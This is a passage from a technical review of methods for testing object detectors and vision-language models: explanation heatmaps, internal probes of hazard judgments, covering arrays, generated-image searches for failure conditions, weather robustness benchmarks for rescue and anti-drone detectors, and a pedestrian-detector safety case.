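It was also slightly faster, at 137 images per second versus 133. The explanation therefore did not reduce accuracy or speed in these tests. But the reported results use one random seed, and the gain on RTTS was measured on only 433 test images. The RTTS baseline also differs between tables, at 74.4 in one and 74.6 in another.

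The gains come from combining the losses, not just from making the heatmaps fit the objects. On ExDark, adding only the loss that concentrates responses inside the boxes lowered mAP from 64.4 to 58.6, while adding only the loss that separates the prototypes raised it to 66.5. The full version also matches each scale to objects of suitable size.

PIEDet's heatmaps explain detections about as well as ODAM's. PIEDet had a better insertion score for the class on two of three datasets, and ODAM had a better deletion score on all three. On VOC2012-FOG, 66% of PIEDet's heat fell inside the objects, compared with 55% for ODAM and 30% for D-RISE, but PIEDet's training rewards responses inside objects. The comparison also used one heatmap per class in each image, which favors PIEDet because it cannot produce separate heatmaps for two cars in the same image.

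PIEDet's heatmap is faithful in one sense, because the detector uses the same responses to choose the class. But like EIVE's heatmap, it does not show where the features came from, so PIEDet could depend on the road even if all the heat was on the car. Tracing the responses further back with LRP, or placing the car in a field, would test for this.

### Excavators, workers and false alarms

A channel for dogs near a frisbee concerns two objects that appear together, but safety systems often also need to know how objects are arranged. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) studied spatial arrangement with two vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. These models are not object detectors, but Zhou tested their internal features more thoroughly than the detector studies above did.

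The models had to judge whether a visible worker was close enough to an excavator to be struck by it, and answer HAZARD or SAFE. Zhou erased all workers from photographs of building sites, then pasted the same worker near the excavator in one copy and far from it in another. Zhou reports that 355 pairs remained after manual screening, but the two batches described in the paper add up to 351. The version without a worker served as a third condition.

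The table gives each model's average score, where a positive number favours HAZARD, and how often it answered HAZARD.

| Version of the scene | Qwen2.5-VL score | HAZARD | InternVL3.5 score | HAZARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worker | −0.79 | 11% | 4.77 | 100% |
| Worker far away | 0.69 | 76% | 8.03 | 100% |
| Worker nearby | 1.31 | 85% | 9.06 | 100% |

Adding a distant worker raised Qwen's score by 1.48, while moving the worker close raised it by only another 0.62. Zhou concludes that the presence of both objects outweighs the distance between them. This comparison is strong evidence for Qwen on these edited images, because the scene stays the same. InternVL outputs HAZARD with just the excavator and the question, so its false alarms do not require a worker.

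Some of the increase may come from the pasting itself, because the version without a worker has no pasted object. Pasting a barrel of the same size into that version would show how much of the increase is due to the worker.

Results on unedited photographs also complicate the conclusion. In one set, with 50 photographs per group, Qwen answered HAZARD for 34% of those with only an excavator (23% after Zhou removed doubtful images), 48% of those with a distant worker and 98% of those with a nearby one. In this set, distance made more difference than the worker's presence. The comparison is imperfect because the groups show different scenes and the distant workers were farther away than in most of the edited images, but Zhou's statement that Qwen behaved the same way on real photographs is still too strong. In a second set, where every photograph showed both a worker and an excavator, Qwen did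 raise many false alarms, answering SAFE for only 8 of 70 safe scenes.

### What the models had encoded

Zhou argues that the models had information about the distance but did not use it enough. The evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's internal values. For the edited pairs, a probe ranked a random near image above a random far one 82% of the time for Qwen and 91% for InternVL. The models' own scores did so only 68% and 63% of the time. Zhou kept both images of a pair out of the probe's training data when testing it on that pair, so the probe could not succeed by remembering the scene.

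The probe may still have learned the worker's position in the frame rather than distance, because the procedure usually put the distant worker as far from the excavator as the photograph allowed, often near the edge. On real photographs, Qwen's probe was only 52% accurate, about the same as guessing. Zhou attributes this to the greater variety of real scenes. The study does not establish that Qwen encodes the distance between workers and excavators in ordinary photographs.

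Zhou trained sparse autoencoders on 50,000 images and found a similar pattern in Qwen. The best single feature for a worker separated images with and without one 86% of the time, and the best for an excavator did so 83% of the time. The best feature for distance separated near from far only 55% of the time. If Qwen does encode distance, it probably does so across many features.

Zhou then changed the models' internal values to look for the source of the false alarms. Switching off eight of Qwen's 784 attention heads, the parts that move information between positions, reduced the difference between near and far images by about 11% but left the scores of far images almost unchanged. Switching off single neurons changed the share of correctly cleared far images by at most about 5 percentage points. Pushing the internal values away from the pattern typical of false alarms had almost no effect.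 These results rule out the tested components as a simple cause, but a model may have several routes to the same answer.

One correction did help. Zhou pushed Qwen's internal values towards SAFE only when the probe indicated a distant worker. The share of far images that Qwen correctly labelled SAFE rose from 22% to 58%, while the share of near images it correctly labelled HAZARD fell from 86% to 78%. If Zhou had instead raised the threshold for HAZARD until Qwen flagged 78% of near images, Qwen would have labelled only 36% of far images SAFE.

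The improvement shows that the probe's information is useful, but it doesn't show that Qwen normally uses it. Zhou trained the probe on images labelled near and far, so the correction adds a separate decision from outside the model. The probe alone was more accurate, averaging 75% over near and far images, compared with 68% for the corrected model. Because the probe fails on real photographs, the correction would not yet help on a building site.

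## Using generated images to find conditions in which detectors fail

A tester can list the conditions a detector may operate under, such as fog, dusk or a high camera angle, then run the detector on images of each and count the failures. This tests conditions that masks and channels cannot isolate. Photographs rarely cover the whole list, because some combinations of conditions are too uncommon for anyone to have photographed. Generative models, which make images from text or other images, can supply the missing ones.

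### Counting the conditions

The operational design domain (ODD) of a system is the set of conditions in which its developers intend it to work. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, write it as a product of factors:

Z = Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ.

Each Zᵢ is a list of values, such as forest, desert, city, mountain and beach. A combination takes one value from every list, so the number of combinations is the product of the lists' lengths. Five car colours, five backgrounds and four car types give 100 combinations. Five factors with five values each give 5⁵ = 3,125, and a sixth such factor raises this to 15,625.

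Software testers have the same problem. According to *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (Cody and Freeman, 2023), most software faults come from interactions between two, three or four components. Testers can therefore use a covering array, a list of tests that includes every combination of values for any t factors at least once.

Take t = 2 and five factors with five values each. There are ten pairs of factors and 25 pairs of values for each, or 250 in all. One test covers ten of them, so the array needs at least 25 tests. In this case 25 are enough. Number the values of each factor from 0 to 4, let a and b run through all 25 pairs of numbers, and set the five factors to

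a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b,

keeping only the remainder after division by 5. For a = 1 and b = 3, the test is 1, 3, 4, 2, 0. Any two of the five numbers determine a and b, so no pair of values appears twice, and the 25 tests cover all 250.

In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) used covering arrays to choose tests for a simulated car with a neural vision system. They looked for cases where the whole car broke a requirement, for example by colliding, because a car's control system can tolerate some detection errors.

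### What a covering array can miss

The 25 tests include only 250 of the 1,250 possible combinations of three values. If a detector misses cars only in fog at dusk near a factory, the tests have a one in five chance of including that combination. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 125 tests.

Metzen and colleagues found an error in image classifiers that depends on several factors at once. Their method, PromptAttack, turns each combination of factors it tests into a text prompt and uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce 16 images from it. For minivans, five factors gave 18,720 possible combinations, and they used 1,230 prompts that together covered every combination of three values. One classifier consistently recognised minivans when only one factor differed from a plain scene. But given 1,000 images of a small orange minivan from behind in front of a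 snowy forest, it labelled 300 as snowplows. It took at least three factors to explain most of the variation in this error.

A covering array can also include a combination without revealing the failure, because a detector may find most cars in a given condition and miss the rest. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that one test per combination may therefore be too few for learned models. If the detector misses 30% of cars in some condition, a single image has a 30% chance of revealing the problem, while 16 independent images have a 99.7% chance. When a test fails, any of its ten pairs of values may be responsible, and the tester has to change the values one at a time to find out which.

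Researchers also disagree about whether coverage predicts errors. The t-way coverage of a dataset is the share of valid combinations of t values that it contains. Li and colleagues argued that coverage does not correlate with a network's error on natural images. Cody and colleagues replied with an experiment in which they trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. When the digits were rotated by 45 degrees, the network correctly classified 49% of the images whose pairs of values had all occurred in training, but only 18% of those with a new pair.

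However, coverage correlated with error only when the four factors included the one taken from a second network, which had learned to group similar images. This is because the other three (the digit, whether it has a closed loop, and how much ink it has) barely change with rotation. A covering array also varies only the factors on its list. If camera height is not on the list, even images of all 3,125 combinations may show the scene from the same height.

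### SCROD: controlling a single car

A text prompt gives poor control over a detector test. When asked for a blue sports car rotated by 50 degrees on a grey background, Stable Diffusion often draws the wrong angle, crops the car or mixes up the two colours. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023), in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, divide the work among several models:

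1. A segmentation model cuts a car out of a real side-view photograph (4 seconds).
2. A program extracts the car's edges, and a generator called ControlNet paints a car with those edges in the chosen colour (20 seconds).
3. A model called Zero-1-to-3 redraws the car from another angle, and a further model sharpens the result (21 seconds).
4. Ordinary software resizes the car and moves it to the chosen position.
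5. The background is either a plain colour or a scene that a generator paints around the car from a text prompt (5 seconds).

This adds up to about 50 seconds per image on one graphics card. Making 16 images from scratch for each of 3,125 combinations would take 29 days, while the covering array's 25 tests would take less than six hours. SCROD searches by brute force, and Boreiko and colleagues suggest a more efficient search as future work.

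They first tested five detectors on plain backgrounds in 11 colours, redrawing each car 16 times. The table gives error rates for the settings they selected, which also differ in car size.

| Setting | YOLOv5n | FCOS | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black sports car at −90° on blue | 98% | 90% | 96% | 94% | 83% |
| Sports car at −50° on grey | 70% | 50% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
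| Yellow sports car at 0° on grey | 94% | 31% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Pink smart car at −90° | 100% | 100% | 55% | 19% | 38% |
| Sedan at 0° on blue | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all settings | 59% | 30% | 17% | 27% | 7% |

In the second row, Faster R-CNN labelled every car an aeroplane. Boreiko and colleagues selected settings in which one detector did much worse than others, so the table does not show how common such errors are.

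They argue that most of these errors are specific to one detector, so the generator did not cause them. If other detectors recognise the car, they reason, the image must show one. The first row does not fit this argument, since all five detectors failed on at least 83% of the images. At −90 degrees the car faces directly towards or away from the camera, and Zero-1-to-3 has to generate that view from a picture that shows only the car's side. In the other rows, the other detectors' success is good evidence that the image contains a recognisable car, but weaker evidence that a photograph of the same scene would cause the same error. A slight blur or an odd edge in the generated image might mislead one detector and not another.

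Boreiko and colleagues then added generated scenery. FCOS labelled a purple coupe on a foggy street as a suitcase in all 16 images when the car was at −80 degrees, but as a car in all 16 at −70 degrees. It also labelled a purple SUV on a foggy beach as a bus in all 16 images, but recognised it in 13 of 16 when it was a little over twice as large.

The 16 images all show the same generated picture of the car and differ only in the scenery, so FCOS's failures on them are not independent. If they were, at its average failure rate of 30%, FCOS would fail on all 16 only about four times in a billion. Changing the angle to −70 degrees requires a new picture of the car, so FCOS may have failed because of a flaw in one picture rather than because of the angle. Generating 16 new pictures of the car at −80 degrees, as in the test on plain backgrounds, would help to separate the two explanations.

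### Fixing the layout of the scene

SCROD places only one car and does not control the road, so the generator may paint the car driving on trees or the sea. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2024) addresses both problems with a method called BEV2EGO. It starts from a map of a crossroads seen from above, places cars on it and calculates how each should look from the camera. A car twice as far away is half as tall in the image. The calculation also corrects the angle, because moving a car to the side changes the angle from which the camera sees it, even if the car does not turn. The generator then paints the scenery around the cars, guided by a mask that marks the road.

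The researchers generated 1,200 random scenes with two cars, varying the background, the image resolution, and the cars' type, colour, position, angle and size. They drew each scene nine times and tested ten networks. For each of the nine images, they took the detector's highest "car" confidence among the boxes that overlapped the car enough. The scene's score is 1 minus the median of these nine confidences. If the confidences are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, the median is 0.6 and the score is 0.4. The median keeps a few badly drawn images from dominating the result.

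Three of the detectors also appear in the SCROD study. In the table, the BEV2EGO score is multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

| Detector | mAP on COCO | SCROD average error | BEV2EGO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5n | 27.5 | 59% | 49.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.7 | 27% | 11.2 |
| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 7% | 31.5 |

YOLOv5x6 has the best mAP on COCO but does much worse than Faster R-CNN on the generated scenes. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that testers should examine a detector's weakest subgroups as well as its average. However, the BEV2EGO score depends on the size of the confidences, which doesn't affect AP. If two detectors find the same cars, but one always has a confidence of 0.9 and the other 0.6, the first scores 10 and the second 40. YOLOv5's confidences include an objectness score, which can only lower them, so part of its disadvantage may come from the measure. In SCROD, which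 is based on the number of wrong answers instead, YOLOv5x6 did better than Faster R-CNN, though the scenes were simpler.

The results also vary with colour. Faster R-CNN scored 26.0 on black sports cars and 7.6 on grey ones. But the 55 combinations of type and colour appear in only about 44 scenes each on average. The worst of 55 small groups will look bad partly by chance, so a tester should generate new scenes with black sports cars before concluding that Faster R-CNN performs poorly on them.

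### AutoODD: choosing the next test

*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) uses an agent based on a large language model to choose later tests from the results of earlier ones, which SCROD and BEV2EGO do not do. The agent receives the list of factors and values and picks one combination. A program turns the combination into an image, runs the system under test and returns a pass or a fail. The agent then reasons about the results so far and picks another combination. At the end, it summarises the failures in words.

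The Bayesian part of AutoODD keeps track of what the tests have shown. For each factor it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result for an untested value from the results for similar values and also gives the uncertainty of the prediction. AutoODD measures similarity with text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of words. In the simplest version, with one tested value whose result is y (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass) and whose similarity to an untested value is k,

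prediction = k · y and variance = 1 − k².

Suppose the system fails in heavy rain, which has a similarity of 0.8 to "thunderstorm" and 0.1 to "fog". The prediction is then 0.8 with a variance of 0.36 for thunderstorm, and 0.1 with a variance of 0.99 for fog. A tester looking for more failures would try thunderstorm next, while one who wants to learn about unknown conditions would try fog.

In a small share of steps, ε, the program overrides the agent's choice. According to the published algorithm, it picks the combination with the highest product of predicted failure and likelihood in real use. In discussing the results, however, Martin and colleagues write that it picks the most uncertain combination. It is therefore unclear which rule produced the results. The first concentrates on known weaknesses, while the second explores new conditions.

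Using a separate model for each factor can also hide failures that depend on a combination of factors. Suppose a system fails in fog at twilight and in clear weather in the afternoon, but not in fog in the afternoon or in clear weather at twilight. The system then fails half the time for each weather condition and each time of day, so the separate models cannot distinguish the bad combinations from the good ones. The agent may still find the pattern in its list of results.

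Martin and colleagues first tested AutoODD on classifiers with known gaps in their training data. They coloured handwritten digits in ten colours, which gives 100 combinations, and trained one classifier without the digit 7, another without the colour cyan and a third without ten random combinations. If ten of the 100 combinations fail, a random search without repeats finds the first after about 9 tests on average and the last after about 92. AutoODD did much better on the missing digit and the missing colour than on the random gaps, because it could use the pattern in the failures.

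### The aircraft test

The second test used AirTrack, a system that detects and tracks other aircraft from pairs of grey-scale video frames. Nobody had planted any failures in it. The agent could choose from these values:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Time of day | twilight, afternoon, sunset |
| Cloud cover | clear, scattered, broken, overcast |
| Background | low-rise city, high-rise city, small mountains, tall mountains, open fields, industrial area |
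| Season | summer, autumn, winter with snow, rainy |
| Weather | none, heavy rain, snow, fog, thunderstorm |

This gives 3 × 4 × 6 × 4 × 5 = 1,440 combinations. GPT-4o created the scenes from templates based on a real aviation dataset, and a program added aircraft moving along recorded flight paths. In one published step, the agent noted that AirTrack had done badly in heavy rain and fog. The agent then chose an overcast summer twilight over an industrial area in heavy rain, and AirTrack failed again.

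Martin and colleagues plot the number of queries for the aircraft test but don't give a total. They report that AutoODD found failures faster than a version whose override picked combinations at random, and found many more failures than a version without the override. Letting the agent itself consult the Gaussian processes worked worse than either override, partly because the agent sometimes repeated a test.

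These comparisons support the override, but they do not show how complete the search was. Measuring the share of failures the agent found would require testing all 1,440 combinations, and Martin and colleagues report no such run. Another useful comparison would be a covering array for pairs, which would need at least 6 × 5 = 30 tests because it has to combine every background with every kind of weather.

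The list also includes scenes that hardly ever occur. In 216 of the 1,440 combinations, the sky is clear during heavy rain, snow or a thunderstorm. A failure in one of these may be due more to the unrealistic combination than to a weakness in AirTrack. AutoODD also records only one pass or fail per combination, so readers cannot tell whether AirTrack always fails in a condition or failed once because the aircraft was unusually small.

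### Whether the images show the right conditions

A generator may leave out the fog that a prompt asks for, so the tester records a result for fog that the detector never faced. It may also draw the fog correctly but distort the car. If the car no longer looks like one, the detector is right not to report it. Metzen and colleagues call such cases false positives and say there is no reliable way to identify them without a person or another source of correct labels.

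A generated image that looks convincing may still differ from a photograph in ways that affect a detector. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews the synthetic-to-real gap, the loss of performance when detectors trained on generated images are used on real ones. The tests here do the reverse, using generated images to test detectors trained on real ones, but the same differences could cause errors.

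*Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (Panev, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough attempt to deal with these problems. The researchers used Google's Imagen 3 to generate 5,453 aerial images covering 304 combinations of scene, season and weather. A second model then recorded the conditions each image appeared to show, even if they differed from those in the prompt. Other models proposed boxes around the vehicles, and people accepted or rejected each box. The table compares these checks with those in the other studies.

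| Method | Check on the generated images | Test on real images |
|---|---|---|
| PromptAttack | another network matched about 89% of car images to the requested colour, background and type | 16 photographs for one error |
| SCROD | comparison between detectors | none |
| BEV2EGO | two networks compared ways of painting the scenery, on 120 scenes | 600 composites of real cars |
| AutoODD | none reported | none |
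| Panev and colleagues | a model relabelled the conditions, and people checked the boxes | three aerial datasets |

Any network used to check the generated images can make mistakes too. BEV2EGO's check also compares painting methods rather than removing individual bad images, so some bad images may remain in the test.

Only PromptAttack reproduced a specific error on real photographs. Metzen and colleagues found 16 photographs that matched the description of an orange minivan in a snowy forest. The classifier VGG16 labelled 25% of the generated images and 8 of the 16 photographs as snowplows. ConvNeXt-B made this mistake on only 1% of the generated images but on 6 of the photographs, so for ConvNeXt-B the rate on generated images was a large underestimate. Sixteen hand-picked photographs cannot give a precise rate, but 6 errors are far more than a 1% rate would produce by chance.

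For BEV2EGO, Boreiko and colleagues cut cars out of photographs and pasted one in front of another. They compared how hiding part of a car affected each detector on these composites and on generated images. The average rank correlation was 0.91 for five detectors and 0.66 for all ten networks. Rank correlation compares only the order of the results, so it could be perfect even if every detector failed twice as often on real cars. The test is reasonable evidence that generated images can show which detectors work better on partly hidden cars. It doesn't confirm any of the errors involving particular colours or backgrounds.

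Panev and colleagues compared whole types of scene. They tested three detector designs, each trained on three real aerial datasets, and report that the types of scene where detectors did poorly in generated images closely matched those in real images. Cities and industrial areas were the most common. They then added about 2,000 real images of one such type to the training data, which raised AP at an IoU of 0.5 by up to 13%. Adding any real images might help, but they report that doing so without targeting these scenes required many more images. This is the best evidence here that engineers can use generated images to decide where to collect real data. But it concerns broad categories such as "urban", and SCROD's errors, which appeared and disappeared with a 10-degree turn, are much narrower.

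### Failure rates without causes

All of these methods produce a map from named conditions to failure rates, or to single passes and fails for AutoODD. An engineer can use the map to decide which photographs to collect next, but it does not give the cause of a failure. If AirTrack fails in heavy rain at twilight, the rain may hide the aircraft, the low light may reduce its contrast, or the generator may have rendered the rain badly.

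Changing one value at a time narrows down the possible causes of a failure, but a single value can change many things in the image. Replacing "city" with "beach" changes the light, the horizon, the colours and the objects near the car. To find the cause, a tester has to form a hypothesis and check it with another change, such as keeping the rain and brightening only the aircraft.

The map also leaves out any factor that nobody listed. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes tests in which a generator added unusual objects to street photographs. The detectors missed some of them, and location seemed to matter more than the kind of object. When the researchers placed the same kind of object at random points on the road, the misses clustered in certain regions of the image. A tester who had listed only kinds of object would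 have recorded those misses by kind, without their locations.

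## From tested conditions to a claim that a detector can be used

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target recogniser that failed when its view changed. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well with one sensor's oblique views of a single surface-to-surface missile. It was then given data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from nearly overhead. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while it estimated its own accuracy at 90%.

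Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) listed the story in its news roundup of 13 December, but nobody seems to have published the program's design, the number of test images or the definition of a right answer. Among later versions, HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* changed the missile to a surface-to-air one, and Military Times added that the 25% was "in real conditions". The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from the story which change caused the failure.

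The gap between 90% and 25% is a failure of calibration. A detector is calibrated if its confidences match how often it is right, so that 90% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Testers usually measure the mismatch by sorting boxes into groups of similar confidence and computing the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of boxes in group b and n is the total. Suppose a detector returns 60 boxes with a confidence of 0.9, of which 45 are correct, and 40 boxes with a confidence of 0.5, of which 20 are correct. Its error is 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.5| = 0.09. If Simpson's 90% was an average confidence, the recogniser's error was at least 0.65.

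A detector can be well calibrated on a whole test set but badly overconfident in one condition. Suppose it returns 1,000 boxes on oblique views and 20 on overhead views, all with a confidence of 0.9. If 900 of the oblique boxes and 5 of the overhead ones are correct, its accuracy is 88.7% overall (905/1,020) but only 25% on overhead views. Rescaling the confidences would not help, because a value that suits the overhead views would be far too low for the oblique ones. Calibration also covers only the boxes a detector returns, so it leaves out any missile the detector misses. To claim that a detector works in some condition, a tester needs the results for that condition alone, including the misses.

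### Rescue drones in smoke, mud and low light

Search-and-rescue teams use detectors to find people in drone footage. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) point out in *AegisBench* that the two standard test sets for this task show calm, clear daylight, although teams often fly at night or after floods and fires. HERIDAL contains large photographs of wilderness taken from high altitude, with 337 people in 101 test images. SARD contains frames from lower-flying drones that filmed actors playing injured or lost people, with 1,097 people in 862 test images.

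Vinaykumar and Kamasani altered both test sets to imitate nine conditions: glare on water, muddy water, standing water, smoke, firelight, rain, motion blur, low light and dust. Each condition has three levels of severity. They trained Faster R-CNN, RT-DETR and YOLOv11 on clear images from each dataset, then ran them on the clear test images and all 27 altered versions. This gives 168 results (28 versions × 3 detectors × 2 datasets).

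They chose each detector's confidence cutoff once per dataset, using clear images, because a rescue team cannot readjust it every time the weather changes. The table shows recall on SARD at the most severe level, unless noted otherwise.

| Condition | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.879 | 0.888 | 0.891 |
| Rain | 0.778 | 0.840 | 0.855 |
| Glare on water | 0.629 | 0.646 | 0.666 |
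| Smoke | 0.303 | 0.319 | 0.391 |
| Muddy water | 0.180 | 0.074 | 0.191 |
| Dust | 0.160 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| Firelight | 0.407 | 0.118 | 0.099 |
| Low light, mildest level | 0.419 | 0.260 | 0.184 |
| Low light, severest level | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The detectors' ranking on clear images stays the same in rain, glare and smoke, but reverses completely in firelight and in the mildest low light. It also reverses on HERIDAL, where RT-DETR has the best recall on clear images (0.792) but finds nobody in the mildest low light, while Faster R-CNN's recall falls only from 0.745 to 0.451. The differences between the detectors on clear images are small enough to be due to chance. A rescue agency that bought the detector with the best published score would therefore be choosing almost at random, and could get the one that performs worst at dusk.

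Retraining is unlikely to change the comparison between Faster R-CNN and YOLOv11. Three copies of YOLOv11 trained with different random seeds had recalls between 0.184 and 0.234 in SARD's mildest low light, well below Faster R-CNN's 0.419. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not retrain the other two detectors with different seeds.

Some of the other losses come from the fixed cutoff. In muddy water, YOLOv11 has a recall of 0.191 but an AP of 0.408 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Precision never exceeds 1, so a detector's AP cannot exceed its highest recall at any cutoff. YOLOv11 therefore puts boxes on at least about 41% of the people, but for more than half of them its confidence is below the fixed cutoff. In the most severe low light, AP is at most 0.01 for every detector on both datasets, so a lower cutoff would hardly help.

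In bad conditions, the boxes the detector still draws mostly stay on the person, so its main failure is missing people. An operator who sees no boxes cannot tell whether the hillside is empty or the detector has missed someone. Unlike the other conditions, glare also causes false alarms. On SARD, the most severe glare raises Faster R-CNN's false alarms from 33 to 655.

### What the simulated darkness contains

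To darken an image, Vinaykumar and Kamasani convert its pixel values into amounts of light, multiply them by 0.33, 0.13 or 0.045, shift the colours towards blue, add noise and convert the result back to pixel values. The most severe level loses log₂(1/0.045) ≈ 4.5 photographic stops (each stop halves the light). They describe this level as dim dusk rather than darkness.

The noise increases as the light decreases. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 corresponds to 0.5^2.2 = 0.22 units of light. The mildest level leaves 0.072 units and adds constant noise of about 0.010. The most severe level leaves 0.0098 units and adds noise of about 0.028, almost three times the remaining signal. A good camera at dusk might produce a much cleaner image. Vinaykumar and Kamasani list the separate effects of darkness and noise as an open question.

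Images at the most severe level still contain some information about the people, because retraining the SARD detectors with extra images at the two milder levels raised recall at the most severe level from zero to 0.121 for Faster R-CNN, 0.059 for RT-DETR and 0.188 for YOLOv11. Average recall in the other altered conditions rose by 0.037 for Faster R-CNN but fell by 0.043 for RT-DETR and 0.019 for YOLOv11, so a tester has to repeat the whole audit after this kind of retraining.

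The severity levels for blur are not comparable between the two datasets. The program scales blur to the size of the image, so the most severe blur smears each point over 100 pixels on HERIDAL but only 16 on SARD. Most people cover a similar number of pixels in both datasets. Even if altitude has no effect, this difference in blur could explain why recall at the most severe level is almost zero on HERIDAL but 0.33 to 0.48 on SARD.

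*AegisBench* is a preprint by two authors at a high school, who have released their code and results so that others can rerun the audit. The preprint treats frames from the same video as independent, so its intervals for SARD are probably too narrow.

### The same flight in clear and bad weather

Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Clear Skies*, studied cameras that watch for drones over cities. They used a game engine to re-create 15 existing simulated flights with rain, fog, snow or falling leaves. They kept the camera, the buildings and the drone's path the same, so each bad-weather image has a clear-weather counterpart. This removes the differences in size and position that confounded the comparison of emergency vehicles.

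They tested seven YOLO detectors that had not seen the weather images in training. On average, the share of drones missed rose by 15.8 percentage points in snow and 12.7 in fog, while the false discovery rate, the share of returned boxes that are wrong, hardly changed. This rate can stay level when correct detections and false alarms fall together. For example, a detector that finds 80 of 100 drones with 4 false alarms in clear weather has a rate of 4/84 = 4.8%. If it finds 64 with 3 false alarms in snow, the rate is 3/67 = 4.5%. Falling leaves were the exception, as they raised the false discovery rate but had little effect on mAP.

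The pairing is imperfect for snow because the original clear images show trees in full leaf, while snow appears only in winter scenes with bare or snow-covered trees. Some of the 15.8 points may therefore come from the season rather than the falling snow. Lenhard and colleagues also rendered sunny winter scenes, and comparing the snow images with those would separate the two effects.

### From simulated weather to real weather

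Vinaykumar and Kamasani tried their YOLOv11 for SARD on 300 real drone photographs taken at dusk or night, and it found 2 of 759 people. This agrees with the simulated result, but the photographs show lit city streets rather than wilderness. If the detector also missed nearly everyone in the same streets by day, the failure would have little to do with darkness. They did not run this daytime comparison, but they name it as the first check to add.

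Retraining raised YOLOv11's recall in the most severe simulated low light from zero to 0.188, but in the real night photographs the model found only 4 people, up from 2 before. An engineer who had tested the retrained model only on simulated images would have overestimated the improvement.

There is even less evidence about real snow and fog. Lenhard and colleagues note that few real images of drones in bad weather exist, and their tests on real images cover different seasons but not falling rain or snow. Adding the rendered weather to the training data changed the results on real photographs. On one public dataset, DUT Anti-UAV, six of the seven YOLO detectors missed fewer drones, but six also had a higher false discovery rate. Lowering the confidence cutoff could change both rates in a similar way.

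Simulations also leave things out. The rendered rain puts no drops on the lens, and *AegisBench* applies one condition at a time, although a flood at night combines several. A failure in simulated fog is therefore a good reason to test the detector in real fog before using it there. Success in simulated fog is weaker evidence, because real fog may have effects that the simulation left out.

### SMIRK: a safety case for a pedestrian detector

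A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Companies rarely publish theirs. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York in which developers produce 34 pieces of evidence, from the system's requirements to a log of its known errors.

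When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, the software sends the camera image to YOLOv5s, a small detector with about 7.5 million parameters. If YOLOv5s finds a pedestrian, a monitor checks whether the image looks unfamiliar, and a set of rules checks whether the detection is physically plausible. A pedestrian in mid-air, for example, would be implausible. SMIRK brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

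SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately small. It covers single-lane country roads between green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. The car has clean sensors and drives at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. SMIRK is not meant to detect people who are sitting or lying on the road.

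The argument starts from two hazards: SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake for something else. Borg and colleagues turned these into numerical requirements that depend on distance, then trained the detector on images of three simulated people. Engineers who had not developed the detector tested it on images of three others: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The table gives their results.

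| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produces too many false positives, so the safety case depends on the monitor. Borg and colleagues conclude that the combined system meets every requirement. But the written requirement for the last row allows two or more misses in only 1% of runs, while the test used a limit of 3%. The combined system does not meet the 1% limit.

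A badly drawn box around a real child also counts as a false positive here, even though braking would be right. Borg and colleagues therefore also tested the whole system, which is the only way to see whether the car brakes at the right time.

The whole-system test divided the pedestrian's position, distance, appearance, speed and direction and the car's speed into ranges, giving 2,430 combinations. It used 25 scenarios that cover every pair of values. SMIRK started to brake at the first possible moment in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to 3 metres per second. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hardly slowed from 16 metres per second. The car lost much more speed in the first scenario, over a shorter distance, so distance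 alone does not explain the second result.

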